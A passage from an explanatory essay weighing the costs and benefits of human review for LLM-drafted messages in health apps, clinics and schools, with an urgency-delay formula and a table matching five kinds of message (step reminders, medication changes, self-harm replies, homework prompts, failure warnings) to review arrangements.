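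The rule doesn't account for consent. A message that gets Maya out for a pleasant walk by making her feel guilty may have an *H* near zero, but it still manipulates her. If a patient has asked for a clinician to read everything sent to him, the clinic can't dismiss the request by showing that review costs 15p more than it saves. Likewise, a net saving doesn't justify human review for someone who agreed to use an app only because no person would see her notes. The Columbia researchers suggest studying whether patients could choose between a quick reply and a reviewed one. For low-risk messages, that seems better than having the sender guess.

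The rule also assumes that reviewers never spoil a good draft. Green's review suggests that they sometimes will, for instance by deleting an accurate warning because it sounds alarming. Finally, the rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but reviewers do worse as their workload grows. Requiring a coach to read thousands of harmless reminders could therefore make her more likely to miss the one about lunch.

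### When waiting is dangerous

For an urgent message, the loss from delay grows by the hour. Suppose each hour's delay costs *d*. Review is then worth waiting for only if the wait is shorter than:

(*p* × *c* × *H* − *R*) ÷ *d*

In the example of the changed dose, the top line is £63.67. If each hour of delay costs £1, the clinic can wait about 64 hours for a reviewer. If the patient is having a bad reaction to the tablets and each hour costs £50, it can wait only about 76 minutes. After that, sending the draft unreviewed would do less harm on average than waiting longer. The clinic can also send an approved text at once, such as "Please phone this number now about your tablets", and have a clinician deal with the details.

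Software can also shorten the wait by ranking messages by urgency. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a tool that a Southern California medical group used to sort more than 3 million patient messages. It was 81% accurate, compared with 44% for patients' own ratings of urgency. The average time to answer a high-priority message fell from 22 hours to 5, but the group also set up a central team of clinicians to handle messages, so the drop can't be credited to the software alone. The tool's designers accepted more false alarms because overlooking a patient who is short of breath is much worse than reading a routine message too soon.

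Five hours is still far too long for someone who has written about suicide, when a bad or late reply could be disastrous. An LLM is also a poor choice for a fast reply to a medical emergency, since most of the dangerous drafts in the Boston cancer study mishandled the urgency. The safest solution is to send approved text immediately and have a person follow up.

### Five kinds of message

The table assigns each kind of message to the least costly arrangement that seems safe enough. These assignments are judgements based on the evidence so far, and no trial has compared the arrangements directly.

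| Message | Arrangement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Step reminder | Automated screen with sampled audit | A note about food, injury or distress calls for individual review. If generated text brings no measurable benefit, a bank is enough. |
| Medication change | Individual review by someone qualified to make the change | If a clinician has already recorded the change and software only repeats it, a template is enough. |
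| Reply to a sign of self-harm | Approved crisis text from a bank, sent at once, with an alert to a person | If trained staff can answer within minutes, they should write the first reply themselves. |
| Homework prompt | Bank, with the titles of the assignments filled in | A tutor who is already in the chat can review generated text. Older pupils who choose personalised prompts could have a screen with audit. |
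| Warning that a pupil may fail | No automated message; the software tells a teacher | If the message states only what work is missing, it becomes a homework prompt. |

The case for letting an LLM write messages without individual review is strongest for step reminders, because most faults are minor and a late prompt is nearly useless. But the team should first compare generated messages with a good message bank before accepting the extra risk of generating them. Participants in the walking study liked the LLM's messages better, but nobody has shown that the messages made them walk further.

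For a medication change, the reviewer needs the patient's record and the authority to alter the draft. They should make the clinical decision before seeing the LLM's wording. Green notes that people work better with algorithms when they commit to a preliminary answer first. A fixed template with the drug and dose copied from the prescription leaves the reviewer less to check.

An app that replies to signs of self-harm needs someone to receive the alerts, including at night. If the company can't provide that, it should tell users plainly that nobody monitors their notes, and think hard about whether to invite people to write about their feelings.

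Homework prompts do not need much personalisation. It helps a pupil to know which assignments are missing and where to start, and an approved sentence can include both. A bank of approved sentences also protects younger children from careless or manipulative wording, which they are less able to recognise and did not agree to receive. If a pupil replies that he is too far behind to bother, the system should pass the reply to his teacher rather than have an LLM try to persuade him to continue.

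With the warning about failing, the fault usually lies in the prediction rather than the text. In the earlier example, more than half of the warnings went to pupils who would have passed anyway. Green recommends leaving a decision entirely to people when it calls for a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not very trustworthy. Both conditions apply here. If 20 form tutors shared the 160 flagged pupils, each would have eight to consider. A tutor may know that one pupil has been in hospital and another always catches up in the last week, and can decide whom to speak to and what to say.

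A university adviser with 500 students can't do this for everyone. Reviewing each draft would be a reasonable compromise, provided that the adviser sees why the software flagged the student and the message doesn't present the prediction as a fact. If advisers are approving nearly every draft without looking at the reasons, the university should stop sending predictions and go back to reminders about missing work.
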